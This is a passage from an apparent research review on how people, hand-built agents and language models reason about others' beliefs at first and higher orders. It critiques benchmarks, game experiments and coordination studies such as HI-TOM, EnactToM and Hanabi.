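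Researchers can reduce the problem without removing it. They can let every learner master the rules first and start counting experience when the partner appears. They can also give the partner an arbitrary convention that neither social experience nor published strategy would suggest, such as using a high card to signal a low one. Prior knowledge then helps little with the convention itself, though it may still help a learner suspect that one exists. A report of sample efficiency should state the practice, training data and instructions that each learner had before the count began.

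### Learning speed at each order

None of these comparisons separates the orders of theory of mind. The video games have no partner to reason about, and The Mind needs only first-order inference. Yang and colleagues leave strategies with recursive reasoning to future work. A brief literature search found no study that measures sample efficiency at the first and second orders separately in both people and agents.

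The closest result, in *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), is about how efficiently people teach an artificial learner, not how much experience people or agents need to learn second-order reasoning. People taught the learner a rule by placing cards. One version of the learner had zero-order theory of mind (ToM-0). The other had second-order theory of mind (ToM-2), so it could detect when the teacher was wrong about what it had understood and change its feedback accordingly. Teachers made fewer attempts to end the session too early with the ToM-2 learner, but the difference was only marginally significant.

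Other studies cover only people or only agents. Participants in Hedden and Zhang's 2002 experiment gradually shifted from first-order to second-order predictions, which gives a learning curve for people. Tests in which language models infer an opponent's level from 30 past moves fix the amount of experience in advance, so they don't measure how much the models need.

A study of both orders would need partners of known order and enough rounds to trace a curve for each player. It would also have to account for how evidence about higher orders can be rarer. Suppose a first-order and a second-order partner choose differently in only one round out of four, and in those rounds each has two possible actions and takes the predicted one with probability 0.8. The ideal observer still needs about 4 informative rounds to tell them apart, but must play about 14 rounds in total. A person or agent that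 took 14 rounds here and 4 in a game where every round was informative would have learned equally well from the evidence in both. Dividing the number of rounds each learner takes by the number the ideal observer needs would separate slow learning from a shortage of evidence.

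## Testing language models at first and higher orders

Language models can take almost any of the tests described so far, because a researcher only has to explain the task in words. A model may answer fourth-order questions about a story and still fail to tell its partner which cabinet to use, so the results do not give each model a single order of theory of mind. Newer models have replaced most of the models discussed below, so each result comes with the models' names and a date.

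### Questions about stories

*HI-TOM*, from 2023, was one of the first tests of language models to go beyond first-order questions. Its characters enter and leave rooms, move an object between containers and tell each other where it is. The model picks a location from 15 options, so a random guess is right about 7% of the time. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (June 2026) gave four newer models 400 of the *HI-TOM* questions, 80 at each order. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the models scored as follows.

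| Model | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 88.8% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 71.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 95.0% | 88.8% | 83.8% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 100% | 93.8% | 65.0% | 62.5% | 58.8% |

All four models did worse at the higher orders, but only Gemma 4's score fell with each added order. GPT-5.4 got nine more questions out of 80 right at the fourth order than at the second, though this could be chance. A model that followed each chain link by link and made occasional errors should usually get more questions wrong on longer chains. GPT-5.4 may have found some answers without following the whole chain, as Wilson and colleagues showed was possible in tests for people.

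Lei and colleagues also made the models reason through each character's perspective in turn. Their method, RecToM, has four steps:

1. The model rewrites the story as a list of events, with the state of the world after each one.
2. For the first person named in the question, it keeps only what she could observe. Where she could observe nothing, it carries her last belief forward.
3. It builds the next person's perspective in the same way, but starts from the first person's perspective instead of the full story.
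4. When it has reached the last person, it answers the question as if that person's perspective were the real world.

In the window version of the Sally–Anne story, the question is where Anne thinks Sally will look for the marble. Anne's perspective includes the marble's move but not Sally at the window. Within that perspective, Sally misses the move and still believes the marble is in the basket, so the correct answer is the basket. An earlier method, TimeToM, keeps the periods that both characters could observe. Both saw the marble move, so TimeToM would wrongly give the box as the answer.

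With RecToM, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 answered every *HI-TOM* question correctly, and the other two models scored at least 97.5% at every order. GPT-5.4 used about 6,600 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) per question with this method, compared with 600 for ordinary step-by-step prompting. Its accuracy dropped to 93% when it had only a list of observed events, without the list of world states.

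These scores measure whether a model can carry out a recursion laid out by someone else. RecToM fixes the order of the steps, much as a designer does for a hand-written agent, and the test supplies rules about what each character can observe. The models had more trouble with FanToM, a set of conversations that people join late or leave early. Even with RecToM, the models sometimes assumed that a person who joined late had heard everything said before they arrived.

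FanToM also shows that higher-order questions are not always harder for models. With ordinary prompting, three of the four models did better on second-order questions than on first-order ones. Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.2% on second-order questions and 77.3% on first-order ones. Lei and colleagues compared models and prompting methods, so these results don't show how people would do.

### A comparison with adults

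Street and colleagues did compare models with people. The journal version of their study came out in January 2026, but the models are much older. They tested Google's LaMDA, PaLM and Flan-PaLM in February 2023, GPT-3.5 in December 2023 and GPT-4 in January 2024. The test, MoToMQA, has seven stories of about 200 words, each with ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten about facts. In April 2023, 29,259 people in the UK each judged one statement.

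The factual statements are a control. A statement with five nested mental states is long, so a reader can misread its grammar or forget part of the story without having any difficulty with beliefs. Street and colleagues therefore matched the statements about mental states with factual ones that had the same number of clauses. GPT-3.5 got only 63% of the factual statements right, so its 53% on mental states is weak evidence about its theory of mind. GPT-4 got 94% of them right, so it evidently interpreted most of the text correctly.

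Street and colleagues count the reader's own thought as the first order, so their orders 2 to 6 are orders 1 to 5 here. The first-order row below is calculated from the totals.

| Statements | Order in the study | People | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 2 | 96.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Second-order | 3 | 92.9% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| Third-order | 4 | 82.1% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| Fourth-order | 5 | 98.2% | 82.1% | 76.8% |
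| Fifth-order | 6 | 82.1% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| All mental states | 2–6 | 90.4% | 88.6% | 84.3% |
| Facts | none | 97.5% | 94.3% | 93.6% |

Overall, GPT-4 and people did about equally well. Street and colleagues also report that GPT-4 exceeded human performance at the highest order, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers used only 14 statements at each order and presented each one in four ways, for 56 results. GPT-4 led by six results, and a single statement that most people misjudged in all four versions would account for four of them. People also did better at the fourth order than at the third. Street and colleagues suggest that a new mental process might begin at the fourth order, but with so few statements, a few awkward ones at the third order would produce the same pattern.

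Street and colleagues also scored people by majority, counting them as right about a statement if more than half of those who judged it answered correctly. If 60% of people had judged each statement correctly, the human score would have been 100%. GPT-4 therefore matched the score of a group's majority answers, and the average individual probably scored lower than the table suggests. On the other hand, true-or-false statements are easy to guess, and the test did not check whether a shortened chain would lead to the same answer.

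### Games with a known depth

In a game, a model has to choose a move based on its expectations about another player. In August 2026 Zhang and Sarkar tested four models on Ring 11–20 and the three games they had adapted so that each level had its own action. The opponents played at levels 0 to 9, so the right response was to play one level higher, at levels 1 to 10 (roughly orders 0 to 9). In some trials the prompt described the opponent's depth. In others, the model had to infer it from 30 of the opponent's past moves, which it could look up.

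The table gives the percentage of correct moves, first with the depth described and then with the depth inferred. The figures for inferred depth are for the opponents that made the fewest random errors.

| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Demand game | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
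| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When the prompt described the opponent's depth of reasoning, three of the models chose correctly in 71% to 93% of trials. Sonnet 4.6 was right only about half the time, but in at least 91% of trials it was within one level of the right answer. It usually calculated each step correctly but stopped one step too soon. It began stopping early at about the depth where the prompts switched from explaining the opponent's reasoning in sentences to giving a level number. Sonnet may therefore have misunderstood the numbering, and in two of the games it did better when it had to infer the depth itself.

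The scoring probably explains most of the sharp fall from described to inferred depth in two of the games. In the all-pay auction, a level-4 opponent is supposed to bid 4, and the response scored as correct is 5. But the simulated opponents made random errors, so this one would bid 4 in about 63% of rounds, 5 in 23% and 6 in 9%. Against that mixture, a bid of 5 earns 4.0 on average and a bid of 6 earns 4.9. A model that followed the prompt and used the history to earn as much as possible would bid 6, and Zhang and Sarkar would count it as wrong.

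By the same calculation, the best bid is one above the "correct" one against every opponent from level 1 to level 8. A player that always made the best bid would therefore score about 10% in this game, or 90% if near misses counted. The models scored 10% to 18%, or 78% to 90% counting near misses.

In the demand game the problem is worse. A level-3 opponent demands 17 in only 44% of rounds and nearly always demands less in the rest. The scored answer, 16, earns 5.7 on average, while a demand of 13 earns 9.4. In the modified 11–20 game, most opponents stick closely to one number, so the two answers agree for most depths, and accuracy stayed above 80%.

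They disagree at the greatest depth, where the models chose 70 instead of 50 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back to the level-0 action. But choosing 70 always yields 70, slightly more than the average of about 68 from choosing 50 against that opponent.

The low figures are therefore poor evidence that the models failed to infer an opponent's depth. The models usually identified the opponent correctly in their written reasoning at both ends of the range, where their moves were scored as wrong. A fairer test would score each move against the opponent's actual mixture of actions, or use opponents that make no errors.

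Zhang and Sarkar did not test people, but they cite a 2024 study by Kader and Lee of two-player guessing games, in which models trained to reason took about three steps of reasoning and people took fewer than two. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports a 2025 experiment by Alekseenko and colleagues in which the target was two thirds of the average guess. The models guessed about 18 and people about 37. In a group of people who average 37, the target is about 25, so the models' guess would be too low, although it reflected more steps of reasoning.

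A low guess does not always indicate deep reasoning either. Teo ran the same game with the older Qwen 2.5 models. The version with 3 billion parameters guessed about 0.9 when its weights were compressed to four bits and 44.5 when they were compressed to eight. If the count starts at 50, a guess of 0.9 corresponds to about ten steps of reasoning, but here it was a side effect of compression.

### Learning over repeated rounds

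Players who reason about others should revise their expectations as they see what the others do. Teo tested this with a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so the group gains from contributions but each player earns more by keeping their own. Over ten rounds, people usually start by contributing around half their tokens and then give less. In the published data Teo used, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round.

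The Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, instead raised their average contribution slightly at every size, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. The largest model gave more when the game had no fixed end, but generally did not give less in a round labelled as the last in the prompt. Teo concludes that these models use a fixed level of reasoning suited to the type of game, without working backwards from the end or updating their beliefs.

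Contributions did not drop in the last round, which is good evidence that these models don't reason backward, though Teo mentions a larger 2026 benchmark in which more capable models did defect at the end. The evidence about belief updating is weaker because the players in each group were copies of one model with the same settings. If they all give similar amounts, even an agent that updates its beliefs has little reason to change them. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model what the others would give on average, it raised its own contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. Placing a player who gives nothing in the group would show whether the model can also learn from play how much others give.

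A model that does improve with experience may only be continuing a trend. In September 2026, Liu, Li and colleagues tested this in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, reporting their main results for GPT-5. Fifty agents each decided whether to join a project. An agent that joined received its own private value for the project, plus a bonus for every participant, minus a price that everyone could see. Each agent's best choice depended on how many others it expected to join, and the others faced the same problem.

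In equilibrium, where everyone's expectations are correct, the number who join depends only on the current price. Liu and colleagues therefore used the same six prices in different orders. A recursive reasoner should make the same choice at a given price in any order, whereas an agent that extends a trend should do better when prices move steadily in one direction. The table shows how far the number who joined typically was from the equilibrium number when the bonus was small.

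| Order of the prices | No history | Last three rounds visible |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Falling | 9.0 | 2.1 |
| Swings that get smaller | 15.9 | 7.3 |
| Swings that get larger | 17.2 | 3.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the benefit of history largely disappears without a steady trend. Their figures only partly support this, because history cut the gap by more than half in all four rows. The strongest support is the result for the larger bonus with shrinking swings, where three rounds of history reduced the gap only from 18.7 to 14.2.

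The agents in the column without history saw only the current price, so the order should have made no difference to them, yet their gaps range from 6.2 to 17.2. Something other than history must have varied between the runs. If the other agents do not play the equilibrium, a good reasoner should look at how many joined last time, so using history is not in itself a sign of shallow reasoning.

### Acting on what a partner knows

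Story questions test literal theory of mind, whereas EnactToM, which Juneja and colleagues released in May 2026, tests both literal and functional theory of mind on the same tasks. Teams of mostly two or three agents work in a simulated house. Each agent has private information, cannot enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. The team succeeds if every object ends up in the required place or state. Afterwards, each agent answers questions about what its partners know, such as whether another agent would report that a cabinet is open.

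In one failed task, an agent knew that a picture frame belonged on cabinet 43 but looked for other objects and opened some drawers before telling anyone. Meanwhile, a partner guessed cabinet 40 and sent a third agent there with the frame. By the time the first agent shared the location, the third had no messages left and the episode was ending. Avoiding this mistake takes only first-order reasoning, because the first agent just had to notice that its partners didn't know the location.

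Every task has a formal goal that combines physical facts with nested K operators, such as "agent A knows that agent B knows the cabinet is open". A program counts the nested operators and rejects any task that does not have the requested depth. Depths 1 to 3 correspond to orders 0 to 2 here, and 112 of the 300 tasks are at order 0. Juneja and colleagues also checked 50 tasks by hand. In 49 of them, the outermost agent could not see the relevant fact directly and had to rely on its partners.

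This check confirms the depth of the goal but not the depth of reasoning needed to reach it. Success depends only on the physical facts, and the questions asked afterwards come from the K operators. A team can therefore complete a second-order task without second-order reasoning if the useful facts happen to reach the right agent.

A second control separates theory of mind from household skill. Before accepting a task, the system runs it with every agent's private information revealed to all. If the agents still fail, the difficulty lies in finding or moving objects, and the system rejects the task. Without this control, 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information. But one success in this condition does not show how reliably the tested models could solve the task with full information, and Juneja and colleagues give the most weight to success in all three of a model's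 runs.

The seven models tested were Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, o3, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. On the hard tasks, none of them solved any task in all three runs, although they answered an average of 45% of the belief questions correctly per run. The table gives both measures for each skill, averaged over the seven models.

| | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved, average run | 18.7% | 5.2% |
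| Task solved in all three runs | 5.7% | 0% |
| Belief questions right, average run | 19.1% | 45.0% |
| Belief questions right in all three runs | 6.1% | 16.4% |

On the hard tasks, the models were much better at answering than at acting by either measure. On the standard tasks there was no such gap, and Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash were better at acting. Three models had incomplete runs, which Juneja and colleagues counted as failures, but the other four showed the same pattern.

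How the tasks were written helps explain the difference. An AI agent wrote them, using earlier tasks as examples. For the hard set, 90% of those examples were tasks that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek V3.2 had failed, compared with 80% for the standard set. The system kept a new task only if a target model failed it with private information and passed it with full information.

Low scores are therefore built into the test, as they would be in an exam that dropped every question a good student had answered correctly. Tasks were also selected for failures to act, not for wrong answers to belief questions, which would widen the gap between action scores and belief scores. The score of zero shows that there are tasks these models fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary cooperation.

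Each set has 150 tasks, but judging by the percentages, the scores cover only 40 of them. Zero successes in 40 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

Juneja and colleagues left out deeper tasks, arguing that coordination at those depths becomes unreliable even for people, but they did not test people on the tasks they kept. A human team with the same rooms, secrets and message limits might also do badly, so EnactToM results do not yet show that models are worse than people at acting on a partner's beliefs.

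### Ruling out shortcuts

A model may know the answer to a famous game from its training data. Zhang and Sarkar cite one 2026 study in which performance dropped sharply when researchers replaced well-known games with random payoff tables, and another in which models kept choosing the textbook strategy after the payoffs had changed. Researchers can test for this by changing the payoffs so that the published answer is wrong, then counting how often the model still gives it. New stories also prevent a model from relying on memorised answers, but only temporarily. Street and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, so the models they tested could not have seen them, but the stories are now public and later models may have.

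Wording can change a result even when the reasoning required stays the same. PaLM answered "true" 73% of the time when Street and colleagues asked whether a statement was "true or false", but 47% of the time when they asked whether it was "false or true". GPT-4 answered "true" equally often both ways. Researchers should therefore reverse the answer options and ask each question in several forms. In games, they should describe the opponent both in sentences and by level number at every depth, which would show whether Sonnet 4.6 had trouble with the depth or only with the numbering.

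Instructions can also include conclusions that a model would otherwise have to infer. In EnactToM, average success rose from 26.7% to 43.5% when the private information could include advice on whom to tell and what to say.

A third shortcut is to continue a pattern. Repeated subtraction works throughout the modified 11–20 game, but in Ring 11–20 it works only for the first three of the nine scored levels, so a model that relied on it would score about 33%. Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek V4 scored 86% and 87% in the ring when given the opponent's depth, so they were doing more than extending a sequence. Gemma 4 fell from 88.5% in the modified 11–20 game to 71.1% in the ring, so some of its success in the simpler game may have come from the pattern. Stories like those of Wilson and colleagues provide the equivalent control in story tests.

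Finally, a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its move. Zhang and Sarkar had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extract the opponent's move predicted in each piece of reasoning, without showing it the tested model's own move. When the prompt described the opponent's depth, the predictions and the moves matched closely. But the comparison leaves out trials in which either one could not be assigned to a single level, so it probably overstates the agreement.

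Statements about the opponent's thinking are an even less certain guide. When the models had to infer the depth, each was right more often in trials where it wrote that the opponent was reasoning about its own choice. Sonnet 4.6 was right in 40% of trials with such a statement and 19% of trials without one. Yet it wrote one in only 6% of trials and still had the highest overall accuracy, about 21%, compared with 17% to 18% for the others.

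Even perfect agreement between reasoning and action would not show that the reasoning caused the action, because a model can select a number first and then write reasons that fit. A researcher can test for this by changing the written belief, for example from "my opponent will choose 60" to "my opponent will choose 64", and letting the model continue from there. If the reasoning causes the action, the model's choice in the modified 11–20 game should move from 58 to 62.

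## Checking whether higher-order reasoning improves cooperation

An agent that reliably reasons to the second order may still be no better to work with than one that stops at the first. Testing this requires keeping the task and the partner the same, changing only the agent's order of theory of mind, and measuring their joint score. If the partner's order also rises, the researcher can't tell which change affected the result. If the researcher measures only the agent's own score, a gain may have come from a loss to the partner. The test also needs more than one partner, because a model that suits one may mislead the agent about another.

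Hand-built agents suit this experiment best because their order of reasoning is known for certain and they can be identical in every other way. Most of the evidence comes from the Groningen simulations, whose ToM-k agents adjust their order during play.

### Competition and negotiation

In four competitive games, de Weerd and colleagues set agents against opponents one order of theory of mind (ToM) below them. ToM-1 agents clearly beat ToM-0 agents, and ToM-2 agents beat ToM-1 agents by slightly less. ToM-3 agents had only a small advantage over ToM-2 agents, and fourth-order reasoning added almost nothing. When a ToM-4 agent played rock-paper-scissors against a ToM-3 agent, the faster learner usually won.

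The gains shrink because a ToM-2 opponent becomes hard to predict. Both agents start with zero-order play and move to higher orders as their higher-order predictions prove correct. Once both play at the second order, the ToM-2 opponent can no longer predict the ToM-3 agent. It loses confidence in its models, returns to zero-order play and soon starts moving up again, so the ToM-3 agent faces an opponent that keeps changing its order of play. The same pattern appeared in a five-move version of the game, so a shortage of moves does not explain it.

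In these games one player's gain is always the other's loss, so researchers cannot use them to test whether deeper reasoning helps cooperation. In a negotiation, both sides can gain. Colored Trails is a negotiation game in which each agent crosses a board of coloured tiles towards its goal and hands in a chip of the matching colour for every step. In the version that de Weerd and colleagues used in 2022, two rivals each offer a trade to a third agent, the responder, who accepts the better offer or neither. An agent earns 50 points for reaching its goal and 5 for each unused chip, and loses 10 for each tile it falls short.

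The table shows how many points negotiation added on average after 1,000 practice games on the same board. The last column is the sum for the responder and both rivals.

| Order of the two rivals | Each rival | Responder | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ToM-0 | 15.0 | 21.4 | 51.4 |
| Both ToM-2 | 14.4 | 28.1 | 56.9 |

When both rivals reasoned more deeply, the joint gain rose by about 11%, but the responder received all of the increase. Each rival expected the other to make a generous offer and tried to beat it. When only one rival moved up to first-order reasoning, it gained about 17 points instead of 15 against a ToM-0 competitor. A study that recorded only this rival's score would have missed that the responder benefits when both rivals reason more deeply.

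The advantage was much larger when every game used a new board. ToM-0 agents then gained nothing, while a ToM-1 agent with a ToM-0 rival gained 22 points. But part of that difference comes from how the ToM-0 agent learns. It treats each board as unrelated, and there are 5^25 possible colourings, so practice doesn't help it and it keeps asking for all the responder's chips. A trained network might apply what it learned on one board to others without attributing any goals to the responder, which would make it a harder opponent.

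In all three versions of the game, first-order and second-order reasoning increased the total gain. Third-order reasoning increased only the reasoner's own score, and fourth-order reasoning had no clear effect. The earlier *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) also found diminishing returns above the second order. Its second-order agents did better than first-order ones because they took competing offers into account. When only two agents took turns making offers on a fixed board, their scores did not keep rising as the order of reasoning increased.

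### Agreeing on a code

The Tacit Communication Game is purely cooperative. A sender and a receiver each have a token in the centre of a three-by-three grid, and only the sender knows where both tokens must end up. The sender moves first, and his route is his only message. Then the receiver moves, and both find out whether they succeeded. If they failed, the receiver does not learn which square was right.

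De Weerd and colleagues made simulated pairs play until they had succeeded with all 56 combinations of target squares, and counted their failures. In the first setting, senders preferred short routes. In the second, they preferred short routes that passed through the receiver's square, as people's routes usually do. The table gives the average number of failures in each setting, in that order.

| | ToM-0 receiver | ToM-1 receiver | ToM-2 receiver |
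|---|---|---|---|
| ToM-0 sender | 771 / 776 | 49 / 7 | 290 / 109 |
| ToM-1 sender | 221 / 225 | 139 / 85 | 108 / 13 |
| ToM-2 sender | 258 / 249 | 52 / 0 | 144 / 0 |

Two ToM-0 agents do worse than chance because they draw opposite lessons from a failure. For example, a sender whose own target is the top left square wants the receiver in the top right. He moves right, up, left and left, and the receiver wrongly goes to the middle right. The sender concludes that this route sends her to the middle right, so he saves it for when he wants her there. The receiver concludes that the route means any square except that one. They fail almost 14 times per combination, whereas a receiver who tried the squares at random without repeating a mistake would fail about four times.

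A ToM-1 receiver avoids this trap. She infers that the sender now expects the route to take her to the middle right, so she goes there the next time she sees that route. With a ToM-0 sender and short routes, this cuts failures from 771 to 49.

With that receiver, however, a ToM-1 sender does worse than a ToM-0 sender, with 139 failures instead of 49. The ToM-1 sender assumes that the receiver is a ToM-0 agent and will avoid the square that failed, but the receiver is planning to return to it. Both agents reason correctly from a wrong model of their partner. A ToM-2 sender models the receiver correctly but, with 52 failures, does only about as well as the ToM-0 sender.

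Second-order reasoning helps more when senders prefer to pass through the receiver's square. The route in the example passes through both the middle right and the top right, so a ToM-1 receiver can't tell which is hers. A ToM-2 sender foresees this and moves up, right, left and left instead. That route also crosses the top middle square, but the receiver knows he would have taken a shorter route if he had meant that square, so she goes to the top right, and pairs like this never fail.

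Second-order reasoning improves cooperation, but only slightly. With ToM-0 senders, giving the receiver first-order reasoning removes about 770 of the 776 failures, and raising the sender to the second order removes the last 7. The perfect score also depends on the receiver knowing which routes the sender prefers, which she does because both agents run the same program. People seem to start with similar expectations about each other. In the original experiments, human pairs succeeded in over 95% of the trials in which both tokens had the same shape. The sender typically went to the receiver's square first and paused there.

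De Weerd and colleagues suggest that deeper reasoning helps less in cooperation than in competition because partners try to be predictable. An agent can then learn what it needs from past behaviour, without thinking about anyone's beliefs. The same agent struggles against competitors, who try to be unpredictable.

### Partners whose orders clash

A deeper model can make cooperation worse. For example, Agnes and Bertram are walking towards each other in a corridor and can pass only if they are on different sides. Both have just stood on the left, as Agnes sees it, and blocked each other.

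- A ToM-0 walker expects the other to stay on the left, so it goes right.
- A ToM-1 walker expects the other to go right, so it stays left.
- A ToM-2 walker expects the other to stay left for that reason, so it goes right.

The answers alternate with each order of reasoning, so two walkers pass only if their orders differ by an odd number. If Bertram is a ToM-0 walker, Agnes gets past him with first-order reasoning but not with second-order reasoning. Walkers who block each other will keep doing so as long as neither changes order. Two ToM-1 walkers both stay on the left forever, and two ToM-0 walkers keep switching sides together.

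Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, using agents built on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Unlike the Groningen agents, these always reason at one fixed order. In one task, two agents repeatedly chose between two options, and the pair earned 5 points for each round in which they chose differently, up to 75 points over 15 rounds. The agents remembered only the previous round, and they started from a round in which both had chosen the same option. In other tasks, they had to cross two small grids without blocking each other and cook a soup in Overcooked. For these tasks, the table gives the number of steps taken, averaged over both ways of assigning the agents to the two positions, with a failure counted as the maximum number of steps.

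| Pair | Points out of 75 | First grid, max. 30 | Narrower grid, max. 30 | Overcooked, max. 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToM-0 and ToM-0 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| ToM-1 and ToM-1 | 0 | 23 | 30 | 96 |
| ToM-2 and ToM-2 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 84 |
| ToM-0 and ToM-2 | 0 | 29 | 30 | 97 |
| ToM-0 and ToM-1 | 75 | 6 | 8 | 44 |
| ToM-1 and ToM-2 | 75 | 6 | 8 | 50 |

Two players who tossed coins would average 37.5 points in the first task, so reasoning at the wrong order was worse than not reasoning at all. Among the successful pairs, deeper reasoning was not in itself a benefit. With a ToM-1 partner, a ToM-0 agent does as well as a ToM-2 agent, and slightly better in Overcooked.

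Mu and colleagues call two agents' theory-of-mind (ToM) orders aligned if they differ by exactly one. But with only two options, a ToM-0 agent and a ToM-3 agent should also succeed together, even though the ToM-3 agent would be wrong about how its partner thinks. The perfect scores therefore show that the agents' actions were compatible, but they don't show that one agent understood the other.

Alignment mattered less in a version with three options, where any two different choices earned points. Two ToM-0 agents averaged 40.5 points instead of zero. A ToM-1 agent with a ToM-2 partner dropped from 75 to either 46.5 or 61, depending on which agent took which seat. Random choices would earn 50. Mu and colleagues also made the language model's output much more random in this version, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the extra option.

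### An agent that adapts its order

Mu and colleagues then built an agent that estimates its partner's ToM order during play. The agent predicts the partner's next action under each of three hypotheses, that the partner is ToM-0, ToM-1 or ToM-2, and responds to one of these predictions. After seeing what the partner did, it counts an error against each hypothesis whose prediction was wrong.

One version of the agent, Follow-the-Leader, always uses the hypothesis with the fewest errors. The other, Hedge, picks a hypothesis at random, and each error makes a hypothesis about 63% less likely to be picked relative to one that was right.

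Follow-the-Leader scored 75 with ToM-0 and ToM-2 partners and 70 with ToM-1 partners, a difference of one lost round. The agent seems to start by assuming a ToM-0 partner, and it corrects this after a single clash. The table compares Follow-the-Leader with fixed-order agents, assuming the partner is equally likely to be ToM-0, ToM-1 or ToM-2.

| Agent | Average points out of 75 | Average steps in Overcooked |
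|---|---|---|
| ToM-0 | 25 | 80 |
| ToM-1 | 50 | 63 |
| ToM-2 | 25 | 77 |
| Follow-the-Leader | 73 | 48 |

The ToM-1 agent does best among the fixed agents only because it is one order of reasoning away from two of the three partners. If more of the partners were ToM-1 agents, it would come last.

Adaptation can fail when both partners adapt in the same way. Two Follow-the-Leader agents scored zero together. Suppose both have just stood left, and each assumes the other is a ToM-0 agent who will go right, so both stay left. Each then assumes the other is a ToM-1 agent who will stay left again, so both go right. Every hypothesis now has one error, and if ties go to the lowest order, the cycle starts again. Two Hedge agents averaged 68 points because their random choices soon separated them. Some randomness is therefore useful to an agent that may meet a copy of itself.

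Language-model agents that estimated their partner's order of reasoning did clearly better than those that reasoned at a fixed order, but they had less of an advantage over agents built in other ways. Across a range of partners in Overcooked, the adaptive agents needed 48 or 49 steps on average, while a network trained by reinforcement learning, with no explicit theory of mind, needed 49.

### Evidence from Hanabi

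Language models do not come with a known order, so studies of Hanabi have looked for correlations instead. Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-HANABI*, had 14 models play 30 to 50 five-player games each. Whenever a player gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and how it expected its teammate to interpret the hint. The teammate wrote down what it thought the hint meant. Another language model then graded how well these statements matched:

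- The first-order score compares the teammate's interpretation with the real reason.
- The second-order score compares the teammate's interpretation with the hinter's prediction of it.

The models' game scores correlated more strongly with their average first-order scores (r = 0.76) than with their second-order scores (r = 0.58), where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner accurately matters more for collaboration than higher-order reasoning does, and that developers should concentrate on accurate interpretation.

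The data do not support that ranking. With only 14 models, the difference between the two correlations is not statistically significant (a standard test on the published averages gives p of about 0.12). General ability could also explain both correlations. Six models scored below 8 on a 100-point scale, while the other eight scored between 19 and 30. A model that loses track of the game will play badly and explain hints badly, however good its theory of mind is. Among the eight stronger models, the order reverses, with a correlation of about 0.60 for the first-order score and 0.76 for the second-order score. Eight models are too few to establish the opposite conclusion, but the original ranking depends on which models are included.

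The second-order score also depends on the teammate's answers, so it does not measure the hinter's reasoning alone. Suppose a player gives a hint so that her teammate will play a card, and predicts that he will understand this. If he decides to save the card instead, both scores fall, although the mistake may be entirely his. The correlation of 0.84 between the two scores is therefore to be expected. The grading is also uncertain because the judge model may reward clear wording or share the players' misunderstandings, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge.

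The best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged only 30 points out of 100, or 7.5 cards out of 25. The factors that separate weak players from very weak ones may not matter among good players. A better test would pair one model with one fixed partner and compare its games with and without a step in which it predicts how the partner will interpret each hint.

Ramesh and colleagues came closer to such a test by varying the information about players' knowledge in Grok-3-mini's prompt. The model played one five-player deal ten times with each prompt. With a prompt from an earlier benchmark, which listed what each player could work out about their own cards, the team averaged 14.5 points out of 25. Without those lists it averaged 15.4. It averaged 16.1 with a prompt that combined the lists with strategy advice and instructions to calculate probabilities before each move. As Fuchs and colleagues found with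 a trained agent, information about a partner's beliefs did not help by itself. But the differences are small for ten games of a single deal, and none of the prompts isolates second-order reasoning.

The full study tested models from 2025 or earlier. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, depending on the prompt and the number of players, which is generally below the level of experienced people. Models trained to reason at length generally scored above 13, and the others below 10. The longer prompt helped most of the reasoning models but hurt nearly all the others, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, which lost 4.1 points.

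Scores from different studies are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 points in two-player games in this study and 6 in an earlier benchmark. Cross-play, in which different models play on the same team, is a more useful test of cooperation. When Ramesh and colleagues tried it, the mixed team scored between what the weaker and the stronger model achieved with copies of themselves. Trained Hanabi agents often do very badly in cross-play because each has learned a private code. The language models apparently rely on habits that other models share, which makes them easier to play with but does not show at what order they reason.

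### People paired with an agent that infers their goals

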